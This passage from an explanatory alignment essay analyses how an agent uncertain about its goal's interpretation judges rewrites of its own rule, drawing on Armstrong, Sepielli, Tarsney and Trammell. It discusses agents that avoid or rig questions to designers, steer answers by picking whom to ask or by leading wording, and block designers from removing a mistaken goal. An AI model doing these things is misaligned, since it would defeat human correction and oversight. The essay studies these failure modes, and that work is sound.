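Even this condition can fail. In one of their examples, five members have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16 of wanting a change. If a change needs three votes, the first three members would vote to lower the threshold to two. If it needs two votes, the other two members would vote to raise the threshold to three. Thresholds of one, four and five are also unstable, so no threshold would last. The corridor agent would have a similar problem if it accepted any rewrite that was better under one interpretation. It could switch from following A to following B because the switch was better under B, then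 switch back because that was better under A.

Barberà and Jackson therefore consider constitutions that have one rule for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. They describe a case from California, where school bond measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, a proposition to lower it to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote. An agent can remove a cautious translation rule just as easily if it judges rewrites by a laxer standard.

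Majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if amendments need unanimity. It gives the members the highest total expected utility, because the larger group gets its way on every question. So if another threshold is better for one member, it is worse for someone else, who can block it. If amendments need less than unanimity, majority rule may not be stable. In another example, 11 of 16 members would vote to move the threshold below a majority, which is enough to meet a two-thirds requirement.

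Equal weights is stable under unanimity in the corridor, again because it gives the highest total of A's and B's scores. But following A is also stable. Barberà and Jackson note that under unanimity any rule is stable if no other rule would be better for everyone. Majority rule stands out because it meets this condition whatever the members' probabilities are.

The equal-weights rule has a similar advantage, as does any average with fixed positive weights, because no rewrite passes the unanimity test against it, whatever the menus are. The rule of following A lacks this protection, because a version that breaks ties in B's favour could replace it.

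### Rankings, scores and the status quo

A weighted average endorses itself without being a dictatorship. This doesn't contradict Koray's theorem, which covers only methods that use rankings, because a weighted average uses scores. On menu 1, A's ballot ranks the right end above the compromise and B's ballot does the reverse, whether the compromise is worth 0.4 or 0.9 under each interpretation. A method that uses only rankings must therefore make the same choice in both cases, but the equal-weight rule chooses the right end at 0.4 and the compromise at 0.9. The theorem doesn't cover maximin either, because maximin also compares scores across interpretations. But comparing scores this way requires an exchange rate between A and B.

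The theorem fits the corridor best if the four translation rules are the options and the agent is choosing a voting method. Treating the translation rules as voting methods for choosing where to stand fits less well, because each menu then has only two options and the theorem needs at least three. The night before, the agent also has to compare chances of different outcomes, which it can't do from a ranking of the outcomes alone.

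The theorem doesn't cover unanimity as a judge either, because unanimity treats the installed rule differently from the alternatives and so isn't neutral. In an earlier working paper (2006), Koray and Slinko extend their result to methods that aren't neutral, but they require a method to pick itself wherever it appears on the ballot. A method that favours the status quo would then have to pick itself even when a rival was in the status quo's place.

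An agent that already uses unanimity doesn't face that test, because its current judge is always the status quo. With maximin as its translation rule, unanimity leads it to equal weights. Replacing unanimity with "A decides" would lower B's average from 0.5 to 0.2, so the change fails to get unanimous support. But if the programmers had started the agent with "A decides", a unanimity requirement would have made that method just as hard to replace.

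## When evidence or the designers could settle the interpretation

So far the agent has had only scores to judge by. But if the designers meant either A or B, one interpretation is correct, and the agent may be able to learn which. It could then rewrite its rule to act on whichever interpretation the evidence favours. Whether every judge would approve that rewrite depends on how reliable the evidence is and whether the agent can influence it.

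### A signal that is right three times in four

Suppose an agent has three options. One is worth 5 under interpretation A and 0 under B, another is worth 0 under A and 5 under B, and a compromise is worth 3 under each. Before choosing, the agent will see a signal that indicates either A or B and is right with probability 0.75, whichever interpretation is correct.

| Rule | Score by A if A is correct | Score by B if B is correct |
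|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 5 | 0 |
| Follow B | 0 | 5 |
| Always compromise | 3 | 3 |
| Follow the signal | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Following the signal earns 5 when the signal is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. An agent that applies maximin to whole rules therefore adopts the signal rule, and no randomised rule has a higher worst score. The same would hold for any signal that is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The agent doesn't need prior weights on A and B for this.

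If A alone is the judge, following A still ranks first, by 5 to 3.75, entirely because the signal is sometimes wrong. If the signal were free and never wrong, the signal rule would score 5 in both columns. No other rule would score higher under any judge, so the choice of judge would no longer matter.

The table counts A's score only where A is correct, and B's only where B is correct. This made no difference in the corridor, where nothing that happened depended on what the designers meant, but it matters a great deal here. If the agent thought that the signal named A with a fixed probability q whatever the designers meant, following it would score 5q by A and 5(1 − q) by B. The lower of these is at most 2.5, so maximin would choose the compromise.

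The agent also returns to the compromise if it applies maximin again after seeing the signal. If the signal points to A, the best option by A is still worth 0 by B, while the compromise is still worth 3 by both. The same reasoning applies if the signal points to B, so the agent ends up with 3 instead of 3.75.

Updating by Bayes's rule doesn't prevent this. When the signal indicates A, a weight of w on A becomes 3w/(1 + 2w), so an agent that began with equal weights now puts 0.75 on A and values A's option at 3.75. But maximin allows for every weight from 0 to 1, and the updated weights still cover the same range. This would be true even if the signal were right 99 per cent of the time, because only an infallible signal can rule out an interpretation.

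The agent could bind itself to the signal rule in advance, as it could with the menus. It could also begin with a narrower range of weights. If it considers only weights strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, the weight on the interpretation indicated by the signal rises above 0.6, and an agent using maximin then follows the signal. However, the agent would need a reason to rule out the other weights, and part of maximin's appeal was that the agent didn't need an opinion about which weights were reasonable.

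### Why an agent may avoid the answer

An agent may prefer not to receive evidence about its goal, even if it would believe that evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how an agent's current values can lead it to manipulate the process that gives it new ones. In his example, an agent assigns probability 0.5 to each of two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which goal is correct, and will fully accept the answer.

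If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. When it values each result by the goal that the answer confirms, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so asking is better. But if it judges both results by its present, evenly split values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem.

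An equal-weight agent in the corridor can make the same mistake. Suppose it could ask the designers the night before and then follow the interpretation they confirm. Following either answer is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 by the agent's present weights, while carrying on without asking is worth 0.5. But asking is worth 0.7 by the interpretation the designers meant.

This explains a warning that Everitt and colleagues credit to 2015 work by Soares. A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function, so if that function changes as the agent learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. In the corridor, the agent keeps the 0.5 if it stops learning and gets 0.45 if it continues. The warning doesn't apply if the agent's goal from the start is to do well by whichever interpretation is correct, because the designers' answer then changes the agent's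 beliefs but not its goal.

That goal does not solve what Armstrong calls the sophisticated version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would make an effort to ask, even though the answer would be the same.

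The agent's beliefs are faulty here, because it knows what it would learn but doesn't act as though it had learned it. A forecaster who knows that tomorrow's evidence will raise a probability should raise it today. Armstrong proposes a similar condition for values, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct.

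He then shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier item or one of the harder, and will find out before it acts whether cakes or deaths are easier. If it doesn't ask about its values, it expects to make three of the easier item, worth 1.5. If it asks, it will hear that the harder item is the correct goal and will make one, worth 1. Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be harder, so asking leaves the expected probability of each goal at 0.5, yet the agent still has a reason not to ask.

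Armstrong therefore requires the expected probability to stay fixed given any fact, such as "deaths are easy". An agent that meets this stronger condition would gain nothing by staying ignorant. But he doesn't know how to design such an agent, and he suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions for an agent that learns its goal while acting on it. Both can be put in terms of interpretations. A learning process assigns a probability to each interpretation after every complete history of actions and observations. It is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the agent expects the same final probability for each interpretation whatever it does. (The original definition uses the probability-weighted average of the reward functions,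 which comes to the same thing when there are two distinct interpretations.)

A process is uninfluenceable if the correct interpretation depends only on the environment, and the agent's history merely reveals which environment it is in. Formally, each possible environment μ must have a fixed probability P(A | μ) such that, after every history h,

P(A | h) = Σ P(A | μ) · P(μ | h), summing over the environments μ.

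Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since no action can change the expected probability of being in a given environment. But some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks either parent what career to pursue and treats the reply as final. For the corridor, we can replace the parents with two designers, Mira and Tom.

| What the agent believes beforehand | Chance of ending with A | Type of process |
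|---|---|---|
| Both will say A or both will say B, with equal probability | 1/2, whomever it asks | uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say A or B, independently | 1/2, whomever it asks | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mira will say A and Tom will say B | 1 if it asks Mira, 0 if it asks Tom | riggable |

The middle case includes an environment μ in which Mira would say A and Tom would say B. If the agent asks Mira and hears "A", it becomes certain of A even though it may be in μ, so P(A | μ) must be 1. If it asks Tom and hears "B", the same reasoning makes P(A | μ) 0. No value satisfies both, so the agent can't be learning a fact about the environment.

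In the corridor, the agent does badly when its learning process is riggable. On menu 1, it can score 1 if it has learned A but only 0.4 if it has learned B, so it asks Mira. On menu 2, it asks Tom. By its own count it scores 1 every day, but it takes the all-day option on both menus, as the equal-weight rule does, and averages 0.5 whichever interpretation is correct.

The agent would visit Mira even if doing so lowered its score by 0.1 under both interpretations. On menu 1, it would visit her and then stand at the right end, scoring 0.9 by A and −0.1 by B. Going straight to the right end would score 1 by A and 0 by B, which is better by both. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never does it, while every riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

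They also trained agents by trial and error in a small grid. Collecting money gives a reward of 10 if the correct career is banker, reaching a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if it is doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. An agent that asks nobody stays evenly split between the two careers. For comparison, they treated the mother's answer as correct and trained a second agent whose goal was whatever she would say if asked.

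| Beliefs about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own accounting | Score by the mother's answer | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
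| They agree | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first row shows an agent asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids a question for the same reason.

Goal preservation wouldn't correct any of this. One can combine the learning process and the reward functions into a single function that scores each history according to what the agent has learned by the end of it. An agent that maximises this function has a fixed goal, so it would keep a riggable process as firmly as an agent following A would keep A. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the combined function alone whether the process behind it was riggable.

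Making a process unriggable is not enough either. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal without changing which side it will play. The process is unriggable because the chance of wanting white to win is 1/2 either way. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with the cakes and deaths, the agent gets the easier goal every time without changing the average.

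As a partial converse, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function, after every history, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. But the facts that the uninfluenceable process learns can be strange. For Mira and Tom's independent answers, one version sets the goal to 1.5A − 0.5B where both would say A, and to an even mixture of A and B where they would disagree. After the agent hears one "A", these two cases are equally likely, and their goals average to A. But designers who both said A wouldn't have meant the agent to avoid the place that B rewards.

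The second agent in the grid shows a more practical fix, which uses a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever somebody wrote an hour ago, it can't change that. If its goal is whatever somebody will write in an hour, it can write the note itself. If its goal is what they would have written if they had never switched it on, forging the note achieves nothing.

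For the corridor, the designers could define the correct interpretation as what Mira would say if the agent went straight to her and asked a prepared question. The agent could then ask Tom only for evidence about what Mira would say, and if it already knew her answer, it could act without asking anyone. But the designers would have to settle all this in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as Mira, and both definitions would have to still work after the next change of world model.

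### Letting the designers judge

With such a process in place, the agent could use deferral to judge the rewrite. Suppose it can ask the night before, the designers know what they meant, and asking lowers its score by c. The agent then scores 0.7 − c by the correct interpretation, whichever that is. Asking is worthwhile if c is below 0.3 when the agent would otherwise use menu-by-menu maximin, which scores 0.4, and if c is below 0.2 when it would otherwise use equal weights. Both interpretations support asking within these limits, provided each counts only in the case where it is correct.

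An agent that judges by maximin no longer has a reason to ask once it sees the menu. On menu 1, asking scores 1 − c if A is correct and 0.4 − c if B is correct, so its worst score is below the 0.4 that the compromise guarantees without asking. In the morning, the agent would therefore give up no score for an answer that was worth up to 0.3 the night before.

The agent has a reason to block the question if its goal is A itself, whatever the designers meant. If they would answer "B" with probability q, following their answer gives an expected score of 0.7 − 0.5q under A, compared with 0.7 for not asking. At q = 0.3, the agent would give up as much as 0.15 points to prevent the question. It could also allow the question and try to influence the answer. Armstrong's examples include choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, and using ambiguous or leading questions.

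His own proposal makes the agent indifferent to the change. When the designers switch it from utility function u to v, its new function is v minus the expected value of v if the switch happens, plus the expected value of u if it doesn't. For a switch from A to B in the corridor, this comes to 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7, the same expected total as staying with A. The agent acts only on A before the switch and only on B afterwards.

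The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the question, but it wouldn't give up any score to ask it either. Until the switch, it would also ruin any amount of B's future score for a tiny gain by A, which Armstrong accepts may be undesirable. Indifference lets designers overrule the agent without making it care what they meant.

The designers may also have no answer. Suppose they believed that the corridor had four places and simply wanted the agent at the right end. If the agent asks "Did you want me at the end of the corridor?", they can truthfully say yes, which supports A. If it asks "Did you want me at the fourth place?", they can also truthfully say yes, which supports B. An agent that chooses the wording can therefore choose which interpretation the answer supports, just like an agent that knows Mira will say A and Tom will say B.

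A fixed wording would stop the agent from steering the answer, but whoever wrote the question would then have partly decided the result. It is probably better to show the designers both interpretations and let them choose. Their choice would be a new decision about the goal, which the agent could have good reason to follow without treating it as evidence of what they originally meant. They might prefer to choose the translation rule directly, for example by asking for equal weights. If they have no answer, the agent has used resources to ask and still needs another judge. When the chance that they have no answer is n and the fallback is equal weights, asking is worth at most 0.2(1 − n).

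Designers will also want to change their minds later, which conflicts with the conditions for safe learning. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They leave open whether some "almost unriggable" compromise would be easier to modify.

### When the designers remove a mistaken interpretation

Learning may show that an interpretation never belonged in the set. In *All of jimrandomh's Comments + Replies*, the Alignment Forum user jimrandomh raises this possibility as an objection to a maximin agent with several utility functions. Suppose one of the functions is a mistake, and the agent predicts that people will notice and build another AI without it. The agent then has an incentive to stop them from building that AI, or to alter it to include the mistaken function.

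Jessica Taylor replies that each function in the proposal scores the status quo at zero, and that the status quo includes people designing the later AI. The agent would therefore avoid making things worse, by that AI's goal, than they would be under the status quo. She makes an exception for a later AI whose goal isn't in the agent's set.

The far-fetched interpretation C, which rewards walking, can test this reply. Suppose the designers are about to remove C, after which the agent will use equal weights. Removal leads to average scores of 0.5 by A, 0.5 by B and 0 by C. Blocking it keeps menu-by-menu maximin in place, with average scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The worst raw score is 0 with removal and 0.2 without it, so the agent blocks the designers. If the expected removal counts as the status quo, blocking scores −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2 relative to it. The worst of these is negative, so the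 agent allows the removal.

The reply works here, but it depends on the agent's forecast of the status quo. If the agent expected C to stay, keeping C would be the zero point and removing it would score +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2, so the agent would resist the correction. If the designers had meant the middle of the corridor, which none of the three interpretations rewards, the zero point would not protect that goal.

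## Whether a higher-level principle can choose the judge

If the designers have no answer, the agent is left with judges that give different results. The night before the menu arrives, A and B each rank themselves first. An equal-weight average, maximin applied to whole rules, and unanimity all support switching from menu-by-menu maximin to equal weights.

The agent could look for a principle that picks the judge. It might trust only judges that endorse themselves, but A, B and every weighted average pass that test, and so do the dictatorships in Koray's theorem. It might instead accept the verdict that most judges share. The night before, that verdict is equal weights, but if the list of judges also included averages with weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on A, following A would win by four votes to three. The agent therefore needs a reason for including some judges and not others, and it can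 doubt that reason too. Philosophers call this the regress problem and discuss it mostly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

### Advice about advice

In *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, Sepielli imagines someone who is unsure about morality and asks a philosopher, Tim, what to do. Tim recommends a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. She comes back because she doubts the rule. If Tim tells her to use it anyway, he could just as well have told her at the start to do what morality requires. If he offers a further rule for choosing between rules, its advice may contradict the first rule's. Sepielli calls this the Inconsistency Problem.

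He distinguishes it from the Guidance Regress Problem, which arises if a rule can guide only people who are sure of it. Since people can have doubts at every level, no rule would then guide anyone.

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) describes an agent who divides her credence between three moral theories. The theories score three options as follows, where a score of zero or more means that the theory permits the option.

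| Option | Theory X (credence 0.5) | Theory Y (0.1) | Theory Z (0.4) | Chance that it is permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| L | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| M | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson gives the last expected value as −2, which doesn't affect the order.) The agent reads Ted Lockhart, who recommends the option most likely to be permissible, which is K, and then Sepielli, who recommends the option with the highest expected value, which is M. Unable to choose between them, she decides to avoid whatever either rule ranks last. That excludes both M and K, so she does L, which neither philosopher recommended. The right option was a fourth one, which she thought was horrible.

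### Standards that apply whatever the agent believes

Weatherson concludes that every theory has to apply even to people who doubt it, so no standard can depend entirely on a person's own beliefs. He would therefore stop at the bottom level. On his view, normative externalism, what a person should do doesn't depend on what she thinks she should do, and there is no separate right way to handle moral uncertainty.

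Weatherson treats uncertainty about facts differently from uncertainty about morality. Someone who bakes a cake for a fundraiser with syrup that might be arsenic acts wrongly, even if the syrup turns out to be harmless. But someone who is almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and is right, does nothing wrong by choosing steak over tofu. He also compares two people who discover they made a mistake. Hannah took her spouse to a good restaurant that happened to serve bad food. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saved for his son's education but not his daughter's because of sexist views he sincerely held. Weatherson thinks Hannibal should feel ashamed but Hannah has no reason to.

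How this applies to the corridor depends on what makes an interpretation correct. If the correct interpretation is whichever one the designers meant, A or B, the agent is unsure about a fact, like the baker, and still needs a way to handle the risk. If it is the best translation of the goal, whatever anyone intended, Weatherson's view suggests that the agent should just follow it. An observer who knew which translation was best could assess the agent by that standard, but a programmer who didn't know couldn't write it into the agent.

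Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, agrees that some standard must apply whatever an agent believes about it, but says it need not be a first-order one such as a moral theory. Without any standard that applies regardless of belief, he argues, an agent with doubts about a rule could act on it only if a higher rule that it accepts permitted this. A rational agent should have some doubts at every level, because the evidence for such rules is much weaker than the evidence in physics. It would therefore never be permitted to do anything, which is absurd. The argument assumes an agent that can reason instantly and effortlessly, so more computing power wouldn't end the regress.

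He adds a simpler argument. Suppose a rule of rational choice applied only to agents whose credence in the rule's verdict was at least 0.5. Then an agent with credence 0.47 that it was required to do something could infer with certainty that it wasn't. If rationality were simply whatever an agent believed it to be, those beliefs would have no independent subject matter.

Tarsney argues against Weatherson's version with an example from Podgorski. An agent has equal credence in two moral theories and can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Each theory scores one outcome at 1 and the other at −2, but they disagree about which is which. The gamble's expected value is therefore −0.5 under either theory. Now suppose the gamble always produces the outcome that the true theory scores at 1. An agent bound by the true theory's expected values would have to refuse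 the gamble, even though it is correctly certain that the gamble is better. The agent can see that the gamble is better only if it counts each theory's scores just in the cases where that theory is true, as the corridor agent had to do when evidence could reveal the correct interpretation.

Tarsney's solution is the enkratic principle, which requires an agent to respond appropriately to its beliefs about how much reason there is to choose each option. In his formulation, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value across moral theories, weighted by its credence in each. The calculation includes doubts about morality but not doubts about the principle itself, so the regress stops at the principle. With equal credence in A and B, the corridor agent should adopt equal weights the night before, even if it is almost certain that maximin is the rational rule.

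Tarsney argues that it isn't arbitrary to count the agent's opinions about A and B but not its opinions about maximin, because a belief about which choice is rational isn't a belief about the reasons for making it. But his argument doesn't settle how cautious the judge should be. He uses expected value only as a familiar example, and says a rule that allowed a wider range of attitudes to risk would work almost as well.

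Tarsney leans towards a more permissive rule, based on stochastic dominance. It rejects an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. With equal credence in A and B, this rule rejects maximin the night before, because equal weights is worth 0.5 for certain and maximin only 0.4. But it permits following A or following B, each of which has an even chance of being worth 0.7 or 0.2. Once menu 1 arrives, it permits both the right end and the compromise. So even if Tarsney is right that one standard must bind the agent regardless of its doubts, the agent still doesn't know which standard that is.

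### Ruling options out level by level

The alternative is to keep appealing to higher-level principles and hope that they eventually give the same answer. In *What to do when you don't know what to do when you...*, Sepielli (2014) suspects, without proving it, that each step up will permanently rule out at least one option. If so, an agent with a finite number of options would eventually reach an answer.

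It can fail if the agent has some credence, at every level, in a rule that permits the compromise and in another that permits the right end. Neither option is then ever ruled out, so the set of possibly permissible options stays the same.

Sepielli is more modest in the essay about Tim. He observes that people rarely feel paralysed by the regress because their conscious doubts run out after a level or two. But losing their doubts doesn't make their choices any safer. A doctor who is unsure about a child's prescription, but writes it after a large coffee makes her confident, is as reckless as one who writes it despite her doubts. Everyone eventually has to act on a rule they haven't fully justified, which he calls a leap.

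He argues that leaping at a higher level is still better. A rule for combining several plausible rules gives each some weight, whereas someone who leaps earlier acts on one rule and ignores the rest. This gives the corridor agent a reason to consider maximin and averaging together before it acts, but no way to decide when to stop moving to higher levels.

### Trammell's theorem

Philip Trammell proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can be uncertain at every level and still reach one definite value for each option. Tarsney considers this the most promising argument that the regress ends by itself.

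Trammell starts with a finite set of options and a finite set of states of the world. Each option has a choiceworthiness in each state, a number measuring how much reason there is to choose it if that state is the real one. These numbers are the level-0 values. A level-1 theory is a decision theory, such as expected value or maximin, that uses the level-0 values and their probabilities to give each option a single number. An agent that is unsure which decision theory is correct has several level-1 numbers for each option, one from each theory, and a credence in each theory. A level-2 theory combines these into a single number for each option, and so on for higher levels.

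A number at level k measures how much the option would be worth to the agent if it knew the correct level-k theory. The agent wants to know the option's overall value given all of the agent's uncertainty, which Trammell calls subjective choiceworthiness.

He keeps the levels separate because the theories would otherwise contradict themselves. Weatherson shows this with the principle that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a safe alternative exists. Someone who is sure of this principle, and knows that she is slightly unsure whether eating meat is wrong, can infer that it is wrong for her. She is then no longer unsure, so the principle makes it incoherent to have the uncertainty it was meant to address.

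The theorem needs the agent to have credence in only a finite number of theories, and it has four further conditions.

Completeness requires every theory to assign a number to every option in every case. Unanimity fails this condition because it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

Continuity requires that a small change in the numbers at one level produce only a small change in a theory's number at the next. That number may still jump when the credences change, so following the most probable interpretation is continuous in this sense.

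Under the Dominance Principle, if all the numbers an option receives at any one level are the same, that number is the option's overall value. If they differ, its overall value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest. Following the most probable interpretation violates this principle because it gives the option whatever number that interpretation assigns, which may be the highest or the lowest.

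According to the Analog Principle, the correct theory is the same at every level, so an agent that accepts it gives each theory the same credence at each one. The argument for the principle is that an agent unsure which option is best should respond the same way whether its doubt is about facts or about norms.

Given these conditions, every finite set of options has definite overall values. Every theory at level k + 1 must give an option a number strictly between the lowest and highest numbers that theories at level k give it. The lowest number therefore rises at each level and the highest falls, and since neither can pass the other, each approaches a limit.

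This alone doesn't prove that the limits are equal, since the lowest number might rise towards 0.3 while the highest falls towards 0.6. To rule this out, we need continuity. If the agent applied its theories to numbers ranging from 0.3 to 0.6, the lowest would rise by a definite amount, say to 0.35. By continuity, applying the theories to numbers close enough to those would also raise the lowest to nearly 0.35. But the lowest number can't exceed 0.3 if it only ever rises towards that limit, so the two limits must be equal.

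Trammell also proves a version without continuity or the Analog Principle. If a gap remains after infinitely many levels, the agent can ask how to handle that gap, which starts another series of levels. The Dominance Principle narrows the gap at each new level. The narrowing can't continue through all the infinite ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past infinity, so the gap must eventually close.

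### How an even chance of 0 or 1 becomes a third

In Trammell's example, an option has an even chance of being worth 0 or 1. The agent splits its credence evenly between expected value and a cautious theory that averages the expected value and the minimum. It has the same split at every level.

At level 1, expected value gives 0.5, and the cautious theory gives (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. At level 2, the agent applies both theories to these two numbers. Their expected value is 0.375, and the cautious theory averages that with the minimum, 0.25, to get 0.3125.

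| Level | Expected value | Cautious theory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.3281 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 0.3359 | 0.3320 | 0.0039 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and both columns approach 1/3. The limit is exactly 1/3 because the first number plus twice the second equals 1 at every level, so three times their common limit must be 1.

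Trammell compares this option with another that is worth 1/3 for certain. The two have equal overall value, but at every finite level expected value ranks the uncertain option higher and the cautious theory ranks it lower. Sepielli hoped that one option would eventually be ruled out, but neither ever is. An agent that checked successive levels until the theories agreed would therefore never find agreement, though it could still discover the tie by proving what the values converge to.

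Suppose the agent in the corridor has equal credence in A and B. On menu 1, standing at the right end gives an even chance of 1 or 0, while the compromise is worth 0.4 for certain. At level 1, the right end is worth 0.5 under one theory and 0.25 under the other, but from level 2 onwards it is worth less than 0.4 under both. With these credences in the two theories, the agent takes the compromise, and by symmetry it does the same on menu 2.

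The levels now determine a judge, but it isn't stable. With these credences, an option's overall value is two-thirds of its expected value plus one-third of its minimum. If the agent averages scores over the menus the night before, the equal-weight rule has an overall value of 0.5, against 0.4 for always taking the compromise. The agent would therefore rewrite the rule that the levels agree on, for the same reason it would rewrite maximin.

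The agent could avoid this by treating uncertainty about the menu the same way as uncertainty about the interpretation. The equal-weight rule then has an even chance of producing 1 or 0, which is worth only 1/3, so the agent keeps the compromise. Trammell raises a similar choice for someone unsure about both the facts and morality, who can handle the two uncertainties jointly or one after the other. He shows that these methods can rank the options differently, but his theorem doesn't establish which method is right.

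### A small credence in maximin

The cautious theory in the example gives the minimum only half the weight, so it behaves differently from pure maximin. Trammell makes the same point with different numbers.

Take the same option, with an even chance of 0 or 1, and suppose the agent has credence 0.9 in expected value and 0.1 in maximin at every level. Maximin always gives 0, because the lowest number at the level below is always 0. The expected-value number starts at 0.5. At level 2 it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, at level 3 it is 0.405, and at level 4 it is 0.3645. With credence ε in maximin, the number at level k is

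0.5 · (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹,

which approaches zero for any positive ε. Any fixed credence in maximin, however small, therefore ends in maximin's value. On menu 1, expected value still favours the right end at the first three levels but favours the compromise from the fourth.

In Trammell's example, one option has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, while the other is worth 0.0001 for certain. If the agent has a credence of 0.01 in maximin at every level, the expected-value number for the first option drops below 0.0001 at level 917, and the agent ends up preferring the second. Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive. The example also weakens Sepielli's case for leaping as late as possible, since an agent that climbs further gives maximin more influence without having learned anything in its favour.

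The theorem as stated excludes such cases. The Dominance Principle requires an option that might be worth 0 or 1 to have an overall value strictly above 0, while maximin assigns it exactly 0. An agent that accepts the principle must therefore give pure maximin no credence. For an agent that currently uses maximin, accepting the principle assumes the answer to the question it was asking.

Trammell also considers a weaker principle that lets the overall value equal the lowest or highest number. His proof still works, with small changes, if the theories at each level that always use an extreme number all use the same extreme. Maximin, for example, values an option by its worst case. But an agent that gives some credence to maximin might also give some to maximax, which uses the best case. With a credence of 0.1 in each and 0.8 in expected value, the three theories give 0, 1 and 0.5 at every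 level, so the range never shrinks.

So maximin either has no influence or, if it is the only theory that allows no compromise, determines the whole result. Excluding it doesn't help much, because a nearly identical theory can replace it. One that gives 99 per cent of the weight to the minimum and 1 per cent to the expected value satisfies the strict Dominance Principle. With credence 0.1 in this theory and 0.9 in expected value, the numbers for the even chance of 0 or 1 converge to about 0.046. The agent would still prefer the compromise by a wide margin.

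The agent could ignore very small credences. Tarsney lists this as a possible escape from the regress but doesn't endorse it. It would stop a credence of one in a million from determining the result, but the result would change abruptly at the cutoff. If the agent ignored any credence below 0.01, the right end would be worth 0.5 when the agent's credence in maximin was just below 0.01 and nothing when it was just above. Trammell notes that levels containing only compromising theories also help, even if they are rare, provided there is always another such level higher up. The agent would need a reason to rule out maximin at those levels in particular.

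### What the agent would still have to supply

The theorem assumes that all scores share a common scale, but the scores of rival interpretations may not. Trammell extends his result from unknown facts to unknown moral theories, but only for an agent that knows how to put the theories' scores on the same scale.

The scale also has to stay the same from one level to the next. William MacAskill constructed a case in which the levels never settle because the scale changes. An agent has two options and is uncertain between two states. In the first state, which has probability 18/23, the second option is better by 1. In the other, which has probability 5/23, the first option is better by 4. The agent has credence 18/23 in expected value, which puts the first option ahead by 2/23, and credence 5/23 in a theory based on square roots, which puts the second ahead by 8/23. If the agent multiplies these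 leads by 23/2, they become 1 and 4, so the agent faces the original problem with the options swapped, and another round swaps them back.

Trammell replies that the agent isn't entitled to rescale only one level, because a number must mean the same thing at every level. He also rejects the square-root theory because its verdicts depend on arbitrary units.

The agent also needs credences, both in the interpretations and in the theories for handling them. With Trammell's credence of 0.5 in each theory and a credence of w in A, the right end has an overall value of 2w/3 on menu 1, and the agent chooses it over the compromise only if w is above 0.6. The theorem doesn't determine what w should be. The result also depends on the credences in the theories. If the credence in the cautious theory is 0.1 instead of 0.5, an even chance of 0 or 1 has an overall value of about 0.455, and an agent with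 equal credence in A and B chooses the right end.

Tarsney doubts that the conditions hold in general. Many moral theories don't score options on a numerical scale, some leave options unranked, and a rational agent might have credence in infinitely many theories with no upper or lower limit on their scores. Trammell accepts that his assumptions are demanding and that people may rarely, if ever, be certain of them. An agent that isn't certain of the Dominance Principle has to decide how to act on that doubt, which is the kind of question that started the regress.

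## How the description of the problem changes the verdict

Maximin, the weighted average and Trammell's theorem all compare A's scores with B's, so they need a common scale. But many sets of numbers express the same preferences. If the agent adds 1 to every score under B, or triples them all, B still ranks all options, and all gambles between them, in the same order. If such a change alters a judge's verdict, the verdict depends on the notation.

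### Three changes that leave every preference alone

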